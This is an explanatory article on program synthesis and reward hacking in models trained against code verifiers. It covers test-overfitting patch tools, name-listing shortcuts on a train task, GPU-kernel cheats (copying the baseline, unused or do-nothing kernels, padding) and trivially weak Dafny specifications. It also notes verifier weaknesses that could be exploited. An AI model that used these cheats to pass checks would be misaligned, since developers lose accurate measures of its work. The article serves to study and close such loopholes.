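*Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), a survey of the field, defines synthesis as automatically finding a program that does what the user intends, as expressed in a specification. The specification can be a logical formula, a set of examples, a description in English, a partial program, or a correct but slow program.

Alur, Bodik and colleagues, in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, give a stricter definition. The user supplies a formula $\varphi$ about an unknown function $f$, and a grammar that generates a set $L$ of allowed expressions. The synthesiser has to find an expression $e$ for which the formula holds on every input when $e$ takes the place of $f$:

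$$e \in L \quad\text{and}\quad \forall x.\;\varphi[f/e].$$

The cowbell program from Tan's first run, which always returned zero, is a perfect solution under the formal definition because the formula required only that the result not be negative. It fails under the survey's definition because nobody who asks how to pack cowbells wants the answer to be zero every time. With the formal definition, a machine can check the answer, but the user is responsible for the formula.

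Examples leave even more room for this than formulas do. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, writes small text-editing programs from examples that the user types. If the user shows that "John Smith" should become "Smith, J.", millions of FlashFill programs may fit, and Gulwani and colleagues note that most of them overfit the example. One program prints "Smith, J." for every input, while another prints the input's last word, a comma, the first initial and a full stop. Both are right on the example, so synthesis here has to mean generalising correctly to inputs the user did not show.

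### How counterexamples rule out wrong programs

Checking a program against a formula is usually much easier than finding a program that satisfies it. The most popular synthesis method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, takes advantage of this by splitting the work between a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes a program that is right on a small set of examples. The verifier then tries to prove it right on all inputs. If the program is wrong, the verifier returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the program fails. The learner adds this to its examples and searches again.

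Alur and colleagues trace a run on a two-number version of the largest-number task. The specification has three parts:

$$f(x,y)\ge x,\qquad f(x,y)\ge y,\qquad f(x,y)=x\ \text{ or }\ f(x,y)=y.$$

The grammar allows `x`, `y`, 0, 1, addition, subtraction, comparisons and conditionals. The learner starts without examples and tries expressions in order of size.

| Proposed program | Counterexample (x, y) | Program returns | Right answer |
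|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| `y` | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| `1` | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| `x + y` | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| `y if x <= y else x` | None | – | – |

The constant 1 is right on the first two counterexamples, because the larger number is 1 in both, but (0, 0) then rules it out. The learner went through about 200 expressions but sent only these five to the verifier.

The result also depended partly on luck. The expression `y if x <= 0 else 1` is the same size as the correct one and gives the right answer on all four counterexamples. If the learner had reached it first, the verifier would have needed another counterexample, such as (2, 0), where that expression returns 1.

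A lookup table cannot succeed in this process. Suppose the learner stores each counterexample with its answer and returns 0 for every other input. The table is right on everything seen so far, but it has finitely many entries and there are infinitely many pairs of integers, so the verifier can always find another pair that the table gets wrong, however many are added. Each new entry also makes the table longer, while the correct conditional stays at six symbols, so a learner that tries short expressions first will reach the conditional before any table of a useful size.

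Training on a fixed test suite has no such step. When `xs[0]` passes the three tests for the largest-number task, the trainer reinforces it, whereas a verifier with a full specification would return a counterexample such as `[2, 9]`. The loop can make up for having too few examples, but not for a condition missing from the specification. Without the third condition, no counterexample would rule out `x + y` on natural numbers, just as nothing in the Dafny specification ruled out the sum of the list.

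Gulwani and colleagues describe a related method that needs a formula only at the last step, if at all. The tool takes two programs that agree on all the examples so far and finds a distinguishing input, on which their outputs differ. For example, `[2, 9]` distinguishes `xs[0]` from `max(xs)`. A person, or some other source of right answers, then supplies the correct output. In one study of programs that manipulate bits, repeating this process left only one possible behaviour after at most 25 rounds.

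That study's tool could search all the programs that a given library allowed. With a language model, the natural candidates are the model's own samples, but mode collapse can make them identical. Four copies of `xs[0]` agree on every input, so comparing them yields no distinguishing input, and nobody is asked a question that would expose the cheat. Taking the second program from an earlier checkpoint or a different model would be a simple way around this.

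### Overfitting before language models

Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, studied programs that fit the examples but violate the specification. They define a task's potential for overfitting as the number of such programs. If $Z$ is the set of examples,

$$\Omega = \big|\{\,e \in L : e \text{ fits every example in } Z \text{ but violates } \varphi\,\}\big|.$$

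Enlarging the grammar can never reduce this number. They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. For any number of counterexamples, if the grammar is expressive enough relative to that number, then for every learner there is a solvable task on which that many counterexamples are not enough, although some other learner could solve it with them.

In experiments, five synthesis tools looked for loop invariants in 180 tasks, using six grammars that ranged from simple equalities to full integer arithmetic. Every tool failed on some tasks that it had solved with a smaller grammar. Allowing multiplication by constants led to 21 such failures for one tool, CVC4. On one task, another tool needed 19 rounds and a third of a second with a grammar of simple comparisons, but 88 rounds and 68 seconds with full arithmetic.

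Overfitting was not the main reason for the slowdowns. Padhi and colleagues found that, among runs of one tool that took longer with a larger grammar, the number of rounds increased in only 27%. It stayed the same in 67%, which suggests that the tool had more expressions to search. Trying small and large grammars together helped with both problems. A version that interleaved them in one search was on average five times as fast as the winner of the relevant 2018 competition.

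All this overfitting slowed synthesis but didn't make the final programs incorrect, because the verifier rejected each wrong one. A language model writing Python works in a far more expressive language than any of these grammars, and a fixed test suite doesn't generate new counterexamples to its programs.

Automatic program repair had the same weakness, with worse results. Repair tools such as GenProg modify a faulty program until it passes its tests. Earlier papers had reported impressive success rates for GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches behind those rates.

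| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a patch that gave the right outputs on the tests | Defects with a correct patch | Patches with right test outputs that amounted to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

Some of the original tests checked the program's exit code but not its output. But even the patches that produced the right outputs were mostly wrong. They deleted code or made a function return early, which removed behavior that the tests barely covered. Some of these patches opened new security holes.

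Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It matched or beat the other three tools, with passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3. They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly, with corrected checks and extra tests that exposed the bad patches. GenProg produced no patches this time, so closing the loophole removed the false successes without producing real ones, as it had with Tan's filtered tasks. GenProg's search space may have contained hardly any correct repairs, or its search may have been too inefficient to find them.

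Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting in automated program repair on 998 faulty programs written by students in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, so they could use one to repair a program and the other to check the patch. Patches often broke behaviour that the first suite did not cover, and less thorough suites led to worse patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. The students also overfitted to their tests, and the tools did no worse than the students. Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting in repair tools that build patches by program synthesis, so the problem is not limited to tools that edit code by trial and error.

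### When is the shortest program the right one?

Synthesisers often try short programs first, a version of Occam's razor. Alur and colleagues also suggest size as a natural way to choose between expressions that meet the specification. Tools that learn from examples use more elaborate rankings, some written by hand and some learned from data, to pick the matching program the user most likely meant.

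A counting argument explains why short programs tend to generalise. Suppose a program is wrong on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. It passes $m$ random tests with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If there are $N$ programs of a given size, the chance that any program this bad passes all the tests is at most

$$N(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The grammar in the two-number example contains 768 number-valued expressions of size six. With 100 random tests and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is $768 \times 0.9^{100} \approx 0.02$, so it is unlikely that any expression of this size passes but is wrong on at least a tenth of inputs. For a class of longer programs with $768^2$ members, the bound is about 16, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Passing the tests is therefore stronger evidence of correctness for a short program, since there are fewer short programs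 that could pass by luck.

The argument relies on two assumptions that reward hacking violates. The first is that the tests are a random sample of the inputs that matter. If the largest number comes first in every test list, `xs[0]` will pass however many tests there are. The second is that the tests compare the program's output with what the user wanted. A specification that requires only a non-negative result does not do this, and a search that tries the smallest programs first will reach the constant 0 almost immediately. An ordinary synthesiser would return the same program for the cowbell task as Tan's model did.

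Shortening a program that already passes its tests does not fix overfitting either. GenProg removes unnecessary edits from its patches, and earlier work claimed that this reduces overfitting, but Smith and colleagues found no such effect.

Treating shortness as a sign of cheating would be just as wrong. Kali can only remove functionality, yet three of its patches were correct because deletion was the right repair for those defects. A short or repeated program is a hack if it fails the intended task, and showing this requires evidence that the original verifier did not use.

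### Telling rules from lists

Helff and colleagues found a way to get such evidence for their train task, in which some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule, such as one about red cars. The prompt explicitly requires a rule that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes, but an ordinary verifier accepts both kinds of answer because it checks only whether the program labels the given trains correctly.

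Their method, isomorphic perturbation testing, gives every train and car a new name and runs the same program again. `train0` might become `t1`, but its car is still red and it still goes east. A rule about red cars still works, but a list containing `train0` no longer matches anything. They count a program as a shortcut if it passes before the renaming and fails after it. The method also catches lists that look like general rules. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has a certain car, or another car, and so on, but it identified each car by name.

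They tested 16 models and settings on 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty, and counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. The table shows some of the results for the hardest five levels, which contain 250 tasks. The last column adds the shortcuts to the genuine solutions, which is approximately the score an ordinary verifier would give.

| Model | Genuinely solved | Shortcuts | Score from an ordinary verifier |
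|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

An ordinary verifier would have ranked GPT-5 nano first on these tasks, well ahead of GPT-5, although nano found a real rule for only about one task in thirty.

Difficulty seems to encourage shortcuts, but its effect is much smaller than the jump from 40 to 458. GPT-5 nano alone produced 368 of the shortcuts, and harder levels leave more tasks unsolved, which creates more occasions for a shortcut. Among the tasks that nano did not genuinely solve, the share with a shortcut was about 57% in levels 6 to 10 and 76% in levels 16 to 20.

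Some models trained with RLVR took shortcuts, and none of the models trained without it did. Helff and colleagues presume that OpenAI's models had RLVR. However, two Olmo 3 models with RLVR took no shortcuts, and GPT-5 mini took none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish a cause.

A pair of training runs gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier, and tracked the reward each model would get with and without renaming. With the ordinary verifier, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary reward kept rising while the reward after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run that rewarded only programs that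 survived renaming, the gap stayed near zero. This is convincing evidence that the weaker verifier caused the shortcuts, though it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of task. The models in the study all date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts don't show how often current models take such shortcuts.

### Four ways to check a passing program

Renaming is one of four checks that a developer can apply to a program that has passed. The others are to run it on unseen inputs, strengthen the specification, and take away any helper function that contains the answer. They catch different cheats:

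| Accepted program | Unseen inputs | Renamed or reordered task | Stronger specification | Helper removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `xs[0]` for the largest number | Fails | Fails if the list is reordered | Fails | Passes |
| A list of eastbound trains by name | Fails | Fails | Fails if it covers other trains | Passes |
| A list of eastbound trains by description | Fails | Passes | Fails if it covers other trains | Passes |
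| `result := 0` for the cowbells | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A call to the farm-area formula | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Testing on unseen inputs catches the most templates, but someone has to know the right answers. This matters especially after a proof checker has accepted a program, because the program already meets the specification on every permitted input. In the cowbell task, for example, more inputs help only if a person or a reference solution can provide the real packing. Even then, a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random ones. New inputs from the same source as the old ones may also share their quirks, such as putting the largest number first.

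A developer who alters the task doesn't need to know the right answers, only how the change should affect the output. Reversing a list does not change its largest number, so a program that returns 9 for `[9, 2, 5]` and 5 for `[5, 2, 9]` must be wrong at least once. But a program that ignores its input passes every check where the right answer should stay the same. The train task can miss a subtler kind of memorisation, because the renaming leaves attributes such as colour unchanged. A model could describe each eastbound train in full and join the descriptions with "or". Only a test on new trains would expose this.

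Renaming can also make a correct program fail, if the developer renames a function that the program has good reason to call. Asking the model to write a new program for the altered task avoids this problem, but it tests the model rather than the original program, and the new program may differ from the first by chance.

Strengthening a specification adds only the requirements its author thinks of. In the two-number task, requiring the result to be one of the inputs eliminates `x + y`, but a specification with several gaps may need several rounds of revision. The added requirements can also be too strict and reject valid answers to a task that allows more than one. Or the author may make the specification exact by writing the solution into it, which creates the problem that the last check is meant to detect.

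Removing a helper shows whether the model can solve the task without it. The old program will no longer compile, so the developer has to ask the model for a new one. If the model succeeds, its earlier call to the helper was a convenience. If it fails, it may have relied on the leak, or the task may just be harder now. The removal may also be incomplete. In the farm task, the postcondition itself refers to the helper, so the developer has to restate the condition, and the new wording may contain the same formula.

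### When is calling a helper cheating?

The program `max(xs)`, used so far as the correct answer to the largest-number task, is a call to a function that somebody else wrote. It is the best answer at work, where a hand-written loop could introduce a bug, but it would defeat the purpose of the exercise in a first programming course. Checking the program alone can't show whether it is an evasion, because the program is the same in both settings.

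Synthesis researchers deal with this by stating in the problem what the program may use. In component-based synthesis, the user supplies a library of functions, and the task is to combine them. Other problems include a complete solution that the tool may not call. Gulwani and colleagues give an example from Sketch, a system that fills in the gaps in partial programs. The specification is a working function that returns `y + y + y`. The partial program returns `h * x`, where `h` is an unknown constant, and the tool has to work out that `h` is 3. It can't call the specification instead, because it can only choose the value of `h`.

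Alur and colleagues similarly use the grammar to impose requirements that a formula about inputs and outputs cannot express. For example, the grammar can limit a program that multiplies two small matrices to seven multiplications. The specification can then be the obvious slow method, while finding the faster one is difficult.

Such a restriction would have helped in the farm task. The helper computed the area as $ab - a - b + 1$, which takes four arithmetic operations. If the task had allowed only three operations and no calls, the model could neither have called the helper nor copied its formula. It would have had to find $(a-1)(b-1)$, and Dafny would have had to prove that the two expressions are equal. The course notes *Introduction to Program Synthesis* make a similar distinction between synthesis and compilation, observing that we generally expect a synthesiser to do more than translate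 a program from one notation to another. By that standard, calling the farm helper is not synthesis, even though it gives the right area.

Whether it is also reward hacking depends on what the task is for. When the task is meant to train a model, as Tan's was, it matters whether later tasks will include similar helpers. Learning to call a company's date-handling library is useful because the library will still be there next month. But someone would have to solve an unsolved problem before they could write a function that computes its answer, so a model that has learned to search the specification for such a function will find nothing to call.

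Developers can check this distinction by listing the functions that a program may call and rejecting any program that calls others. Copying is harder to detect. If a program's code nearly matches a helper's forty-line search algorithm, that is good evidence that the model copied it, but a model that knows the standard algorithm might write almost the same forty lines without looking at the helper.

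## What other shortcuts have been found, and what closed them?

Models have learned shortcuts in GPU programming, specification writing, contest programming and software repair. Developers usually respond by adding a check for the shortcut they noticed. Some of these checks worked well, but models often learned a less obvious shortcut that passed the new check.

### Copying the program in the prompt

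A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor and does one piece of numerical work, such as multiplying two matrices. Fast kernels make AI systems cheaper to run, but few programmers can write them. KernelBench, a common benchmark for this skill, has 250 tasks. In each task, the model receives a working program in PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, and has to write a faster version with custom kernels. Level 1 covers single operations, Level 2 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 whole networks. On Level 2, a good kernel can fuse several operations, doing them together so that the processor moves less data to and from memory.

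The model therefore starts with a correct program in its prompt, as Tan's model did when a helper function contained the formula. The verifier runs the old and new programs on random inputs, compares their outputs and times them, and a copy of the original passes.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programming. An incorrect kernel earned nothing, and a correct one earned

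$$0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{PyTorch}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},$$

where $T$ is the running time. A copy of the original runs at the same speed and earns 1.3. An honest kernel that takes twice as long earns only 0.8, although it is much harder to write. Beating PyTorch is difficult because experts have already tuned its operators. Before training, only 11% of attempts by the model QwQ-32B produced a correct kernel, and 3% produced one at least as fast as PyTorch, even with eight tries per attempt.

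In early experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch program, either directly or by inheriting its methods. Baronio and colleagues attribute this to the advantage a copy receives when every genuine kernel in its group fails and it alone is accepted. They switched to QwQ-32B, which could write some correct kernels. On Level 2, however, this model took another shortcut by fusing simple operations, such as taking a maximum, and leaving expensive ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any program that used PyTorch's functional operators.

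With 16 attempts of eight tries each, the model found a correct kernel for 82% of the test tasks after training, up from 56% before. Its best kernels averaged 1.10 times PyTorch's speed, up from 0.53, counting each failed task as zero. Copying can't explain these gains, because the evaluation rejected it too, but the figures don't measure how much the ban reduced cheating. The researchers also tried giving partial reward to incorrect kernels that compiled or ran. The model then wrote kernels that only compiled, as Tan's model may have done to collect its 0.1 reward.

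### Adding a kernel that does nothing

A simpler check is to look for a custom kernel in the code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTriton*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write Triton, a language for GPU kernels that resembles Python. Programmers mark each Triton kernel with the line `@triton.jit`. In one training run, a program earned reward for passing the tests. In another, it also had to pass an automatic check that it was written in Triton. The table counts the programs without the marker on two benchmarks:

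| Model | TritonBench-T (166 tasks) | KernelBench Level 1 (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on Triton | 66 | 10 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 4 | 4 |
| After reinforcement learning with tests only | 18 | 25 |
| After reinforcement learning with tests and the Triton check | 5 | 6 |

Rewarding test results alone undid much of what the model had learned from supervised examples. Checking each program for a kernel marker prevented this, but a program can contain the marker and still do all its computation in PyTorch. Li and colleagues found programs that defined a kernel but never called it. When they skipped supervised fine-tuning, the reward still rose, but mostly through hacking.

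Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, list six such cheats. Here is an invented example of one of them:

```
y = torch.matmul(a, b)    # PyTorch multiplies the matrices
return copy_kernel(y)     # the custom kernel copies the result
```

The kernel runs and the output is correct, but the kernel contributes nothing to it. To detect cheats, Tehrani and colleagues first use a reachability check, which follows every function name in the code from the program's starting point to see whether any leads to a kernel. Programs that pass then go to GPT-5, which checks them for known and new cheats.

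*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead records which Triton kernels the processor launches. It runs each program in both PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, because one program had skipped the real computation in the mode used for timing. The table shows which of the six cheats each automatic check would catch. The last column assumes a complete ban on PyTorch's own operators, as in a stricter version of the rule for Kevin.

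| Cheat | Look for the marker | Reachability check | Record of launches | Ban on PyTorch operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the original operator and write no kernel | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Define a kernel but never call it | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Call a kernel only in a branch that never runs | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Copy PyTorch's result with a kernel | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
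| Use a kernel to add zero or multiply by one | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Run a kernel and ignore its output | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The ban catches every cheat in the list because they all use PyTorch for the real computation. But it also rejects programs that sensibly leave one operation to PyTorch and speed up the rest.

### How much the stricter checks changed

A stricter verifier can greatly lower a model's score. Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, check that a program calls its kernels and does not hand the main computation to PyTorch. They use fixed rules and a language model as a judge. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which at least one of ten programs was correct, with and without this extra check:

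| Model | Level 1, without | Level 1, with | Level 2, without | Level 2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| TritonRL | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| Claude 3.7 | 73 | 63 | 65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 69 | 79 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87 | 81 | 81 | 15 |

AutoTriton led on Level 2 until the check removed almost all its successes. TritonRL, which trained with the check, kept more of its score, but the two models also differ in their training data and rewards, so the check may not explain the whole difference. The general-purpose models also lost most of their Level 2 successes, although they hadn't trained on AutoTriton's reward. Leaving the hard operations to PyTorch therefore seems to be common among models, and a weak reward is only part of the cause because it also fails to correct what models already do.

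The check also made success rarer on hard tasks, as better specifications did in Tan's second experiment. A model trained only on Level 2 tasks scored 16% on Level 2, while one trained only on Level 1 tasks scored 23% on Level 2. Woo and colleagues suggest that the harder tasks yielded too few rewards to learn from.

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a check improves training. They trained one model with their check, which records launches, and another without it, keeping the other settings the same. They then evaluated both models with the check on. The share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch stopped rising after about 50 steps for the model trained without the check, but kept rising to a much higher level for the other. In a larger model trained with the check, the proportion of cheating programs on Level 2 fell from about 20% to 3%.

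That 3% includes only the cheats that the check can detect. The same paper found cheating in about 10% of AutoTriton's Level 1 programs and counted 30.6% of its Level 2 programs as correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. Woo and colleagues accepted an AutoTriton program for only 1% of Level 2 tasks, even with ten tries. The two evaluations used different settings, but the results probably differ mainly because the first accepts a program with any working kernel, while the second requires the kernels to do the main computation.

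### Correct work of little value

Many of the disputed programs contain a real kernel that does a trivial part of the job. For example, a model might write a kernel for a final summation and leave everything before it to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization and distinguish it from reward hacking. The program is correct, its kernel does useful work, and the timer measures its speed accurately, but the program isn't much faster than the original.

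Their reward encouraged this. A correct program earned 1 plus its speed relative to PyTorch, capped at 3. A lazy program that ran as fast as the original therefore earned 2, while one that ran 20% faster earned 2.2. If attempts at the faster program fail more than about 9% of the time, their average reward is lower than that of a lazy program that always works.

During training, the share of programs at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 20% faster levelled off after about 100 steps. The researchers first suspected unstable training, so they discarded samples whose probabilities differed too much between the software that generated the programs and the software that trained the model. Training became more stable, but the share of substantially faster programs still did not rise much.

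They then changed the reward so that a correct program earned a bonus equal to the fraction of its processor time spent in the model's own kernels, as measured by a profiler. This fraction was 0.014% in one lazy program and 86.15% in a better one. If the ambitious program in the example above earned a bonus of 0.86, its reward would be 3.06, and trying it would be worthwhile with a success rate of only about 65%. The trainer also discarded most programs whose own kernels took up less than 40% of that time, and all of those below 30%. Together, these changes raised the share of programs at least 20% faster than PyTorch. After all training, the eight-billion-parameter model reached 20.0% on Level 2, compared with 5.6% before reinforcement learning.

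The bonus has a weakness of its own. Suppose the original program takes time $R$, and the model adds a useless kernel that takes time $t$. Its relative speed and its bonus then add up to

$$\frac{R}{R+t} + \frac{t}{R+t} = 1.$$

The total reward is 2 however slow the useless kernel is, so the reward does not discourage this padding. The filter could even favour padding, because it would keep a useless kernel that takes up 40% of the program's time but reject a small useful one. Padding cannot have become dominant in these runs, because padded programs are slower than the original and the share of faster programs rose.

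Leaving an operation to PyTorch is sometimes a reasonable engineering decision. One of the better programs still used PyTorch for a convolution, because Nvidia's library already performs convolutions very efficiently and the model could not match it. A rule forbidding all use of PyTorch would have rejected this program.

Another way to discourage lazy programs is to compare them with a faster baseline, such as code from PyTorch's compiler, which can fuse operations automatically. Of the Level 2 programs written by Dr. Kernel's 14-billion-parameter model, 25.6% were at least 20% faster than ordinary PyTorch, but only 1.9% were that much faster than compiled PyTorch. For GPT-5, the shares were 28.6% and 3.6%. Tehrani and colleagues used compiled PyTorch as the baseline in their reward. Their training raised GPT-5's rate of correct programs from 43.7% to 77.0% and the share that beat compiled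 PyTorch from 14.8% to 21.8%. They did not measure how much their checks for cheating contributed.

### Specifications that rule out almost nothing

In Tan's experiments, the model had to write a program that met a specification. Other researchers reverse the task by giving the model a program and asking it to write the specification and any loop invariants the proof needs. A proof checker can confirm that the program meets the specification, but the easiest specification to prove is one that every program meets, such as `ensures true`.

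Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, found that models rewarded only for proofs learned to write such weak specifications. They added a reward for matching or improving on a reference specification, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. The new specification has to pass two logical tests:

$$\text{pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow \text{pre}_{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (\text{post}_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow \text{post}_{\text{ref}}).$$

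The first test checks that the new specification covers every input the reference covers. The second checks that, on those inputs, the new postcondition guarantees at least as much as the reference's. For the largest-number task, a good reference requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every other item. A specification that doesn't require the result to be in the list fails the second test, because it would allow a result of 100 for `[9, 2, 5]`.

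A model could satisfy the second test with `ensures false`, because a false statement implies everything. But no program that returns a result can meet that postcondition, so the proof would fail. Adding `requires false`, which excludes every input, would make the proof succeed, but the specification would then fail the first test. Both tests and the proof are therefore necessary.

The table shows the percentage of specifications that Dafny could prove and the percentage that were at least as strong as the reference:

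| Training | 3B model: proved | 3B model: strong | 14B model: proved | 14B model: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 48.0 | 26.6 | 62.9 | 34.2 |
| Reward for proofs | 85.2 | 30.7 | 92.6 | 37.3 |
| Reward for proofs and strength | 75.0 | 44.7 | 85.9 | 55.3 |

For the larger model, the proof reward added 30 percentage points to the proof rate but only three to the share of strong specifications. The second reward gave up some proofs and made many more of the specifications useful. The difference shows in a task that finds a princess, marked `p`, on a grid. The model with the proof reward guaranteed only that each coordinate was at least −1 and within the grid's size. The model with both rewards guaranteed that the square contained `p` if neither coordinate was −1, and that the grid had no `p` if both were. (As printed, its specification places no condition on results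 with exactly one −1.)

The method works only as well as the reference, because a model that matches a weak reference gets no further reward for improving. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore use examples to measure a specification's strength. They run the program on an input, replace its output with a wrong one, and check whether the specification rejects the wrong output. Their example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list. The weak specification in the table applies only to non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every item. The stronger one also requires the result to be in the list.

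| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` | 5 | 14, the sum | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| `[]` | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

A specification earns 0.05 if the software can extract it from the model's answer, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if Dafny proves it. A proved specification also earns up to 0.50, depending on the share of wrong outputs it rejects. The weak specification earns 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875, so adding the missing condition for empty lists still raises the model's reward.

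Under this scheme, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, while a serious specification that compiled but was not proved would earn 0.20. To prevent the model from exploiting this, Huang and colleagues give zero reward for trivial specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`, and for outputs that change the program or assume what they should prove. The model could still write a condition that is only slightly less trivial, but the examples would then limit its reward.

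Their ablation experiments removed parts of the reward when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Before reinforcement learning, the model's specifications rejected 17.80% of the wrong outputs on a difficult benchmark. Training with the full reward raised this to 22.24%, and training without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs raised it to 19.11%. Removing the reward for proofs gave the highest figure, 29.42%, but the model then proved fewer specifications than before reinforcement learning, and specifications that reject wrong outputs are of little use if they don't also describe the program. The experiments did not remove the rule against trivial specifications, so its effect is unknown.

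Huang and colleagues compared their example-based reward with a Re:Form-style reward on a seven-billion-parameter model. Before reinforcement learning, the model's specifications rejected 18.15% of wrong outputs. This fell to 17.58% after training with the Re:Form-style reward and rose to 24.30% after training with the example-based one. The share of programs with a proved specification among eight attempts rose from 11.21% to 14.22% with the Re:Form-style reward and to 16.81% with the example-based one. The paper describes the latter increase as a 50% improvement, but it is a gain of only 5.6 percentage points.

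The graded reward helped when the task was to specify a function that reports whether a list contains a given name. The reference specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The Re:Form-style model wrote a specification that rejected five. This was stronger than the reference, so it already earned full reward, and the model could not earn more by rejecting the other three. The model trained on examples found a specification that rejected all eight.

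Neither reward can reveal that the program itself is wrong. If a function meant to return the largest number in a list returns `xs[0]` by mistake, its most accurate specification will require it to return the first item. That specification still helps a reader who notices that it describes the wrong task.

### Stronger tests for contest programs

Contest problems usually come with a few visible sample tests and a larger hidden set. In *X-Coder*'s audit, the hidden tests rejected 59 of the 60 suspicious programs, so a model gains little by hard-coding the sample answers unless passing the samples is rewarded separately. A wrong program that happens to pass the hidden tests too can still be rewarded.

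The HardTestGen paper, which presents a tool for generating more demanding tests, cites an estimate that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. This figure depends on the programs as well as the tests. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If a model is correct half the time, about 5% of its accepted programs are wrong. If it is correct only 5% of the time, about 49% are wrong. With tests that accept only 0.5% of wrong programs, that share falls to about 9%. Better tests therefore help most on tasks the model rarely solves, where false positives are also most likely to be the only programs rewarded.

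Developers can strengthen a test suite by adding very large inputs to expose slow programs and unusual inputs to expose forgotten cases. A trusted solution can supply the expected outputs, but any bug in it will make the tests reject correct programs. For GPU kernels, Woo and colleagues added up to five new input shapes to each training task. One version of their model improved from 76% to 88% on Level 1, but another stayed at 78%. Zhang compared the original and extended MBPP tests and also found little effect on accuracy, so stronger tests do not always produce a better model, even when they remove false rewards.

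### Testing the verifier before training

Developers can also look for a verifier's faults before they train a model on it. Fuzzing, a standard way to test software, feeds a program many random or unusual inputs to make it fail. A verifier's inputs are candidate programs, so a developer can submit ones that are certainly wrong, such as programs that return a constant, repeat their input or stop immediately, and investigate every acceptance. The developer can also submit correct programs written in unusual ways to find cases where the verifier rejects good work.

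Submitting a deliberately wrong kernel before training can expose problems that are hard to notice by reading the tests. Tehrani and colleagues accept a kernel if each of its outputs is within 0.001 of the right answer. That tolerance is too loose for a softmax over 100,000 numbers, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The average share is 0.00001, and with ordinary random inputs even the largest is usually below 0.001, so a kernel that returned only zeros would usually pass. A developer who submitted that kernel before training would find the fault in one run and could measure errors relative to the size of the right answer instead.

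Tehrani and colleagues found some KernelBench tasks that a program could solve by filling its output with a constant or by doing nothing, and they removed those tasks from their version. Fuzzing works well for such faults because the same few wrong programs can test every task. If Li, Pandey and Chen are right that an answer accepted on many tasks gains the most from training, these cheats are also the most likely to spread. Fuzzing is less likely to find a cheat that requires a clever idea, because someone or something has to generate it first.

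### Why a fixed reward can stop working

Some software repair tasks use bugs from public projects whose developers have already published a fix. A model with internet access can look up the fix and copy it, which the Qwen Team treats as reward hacking in *The Verification Horizon*. A weaker model with the same access may fail to find the fix, so the environment can appear safe until a more capable model uses it.

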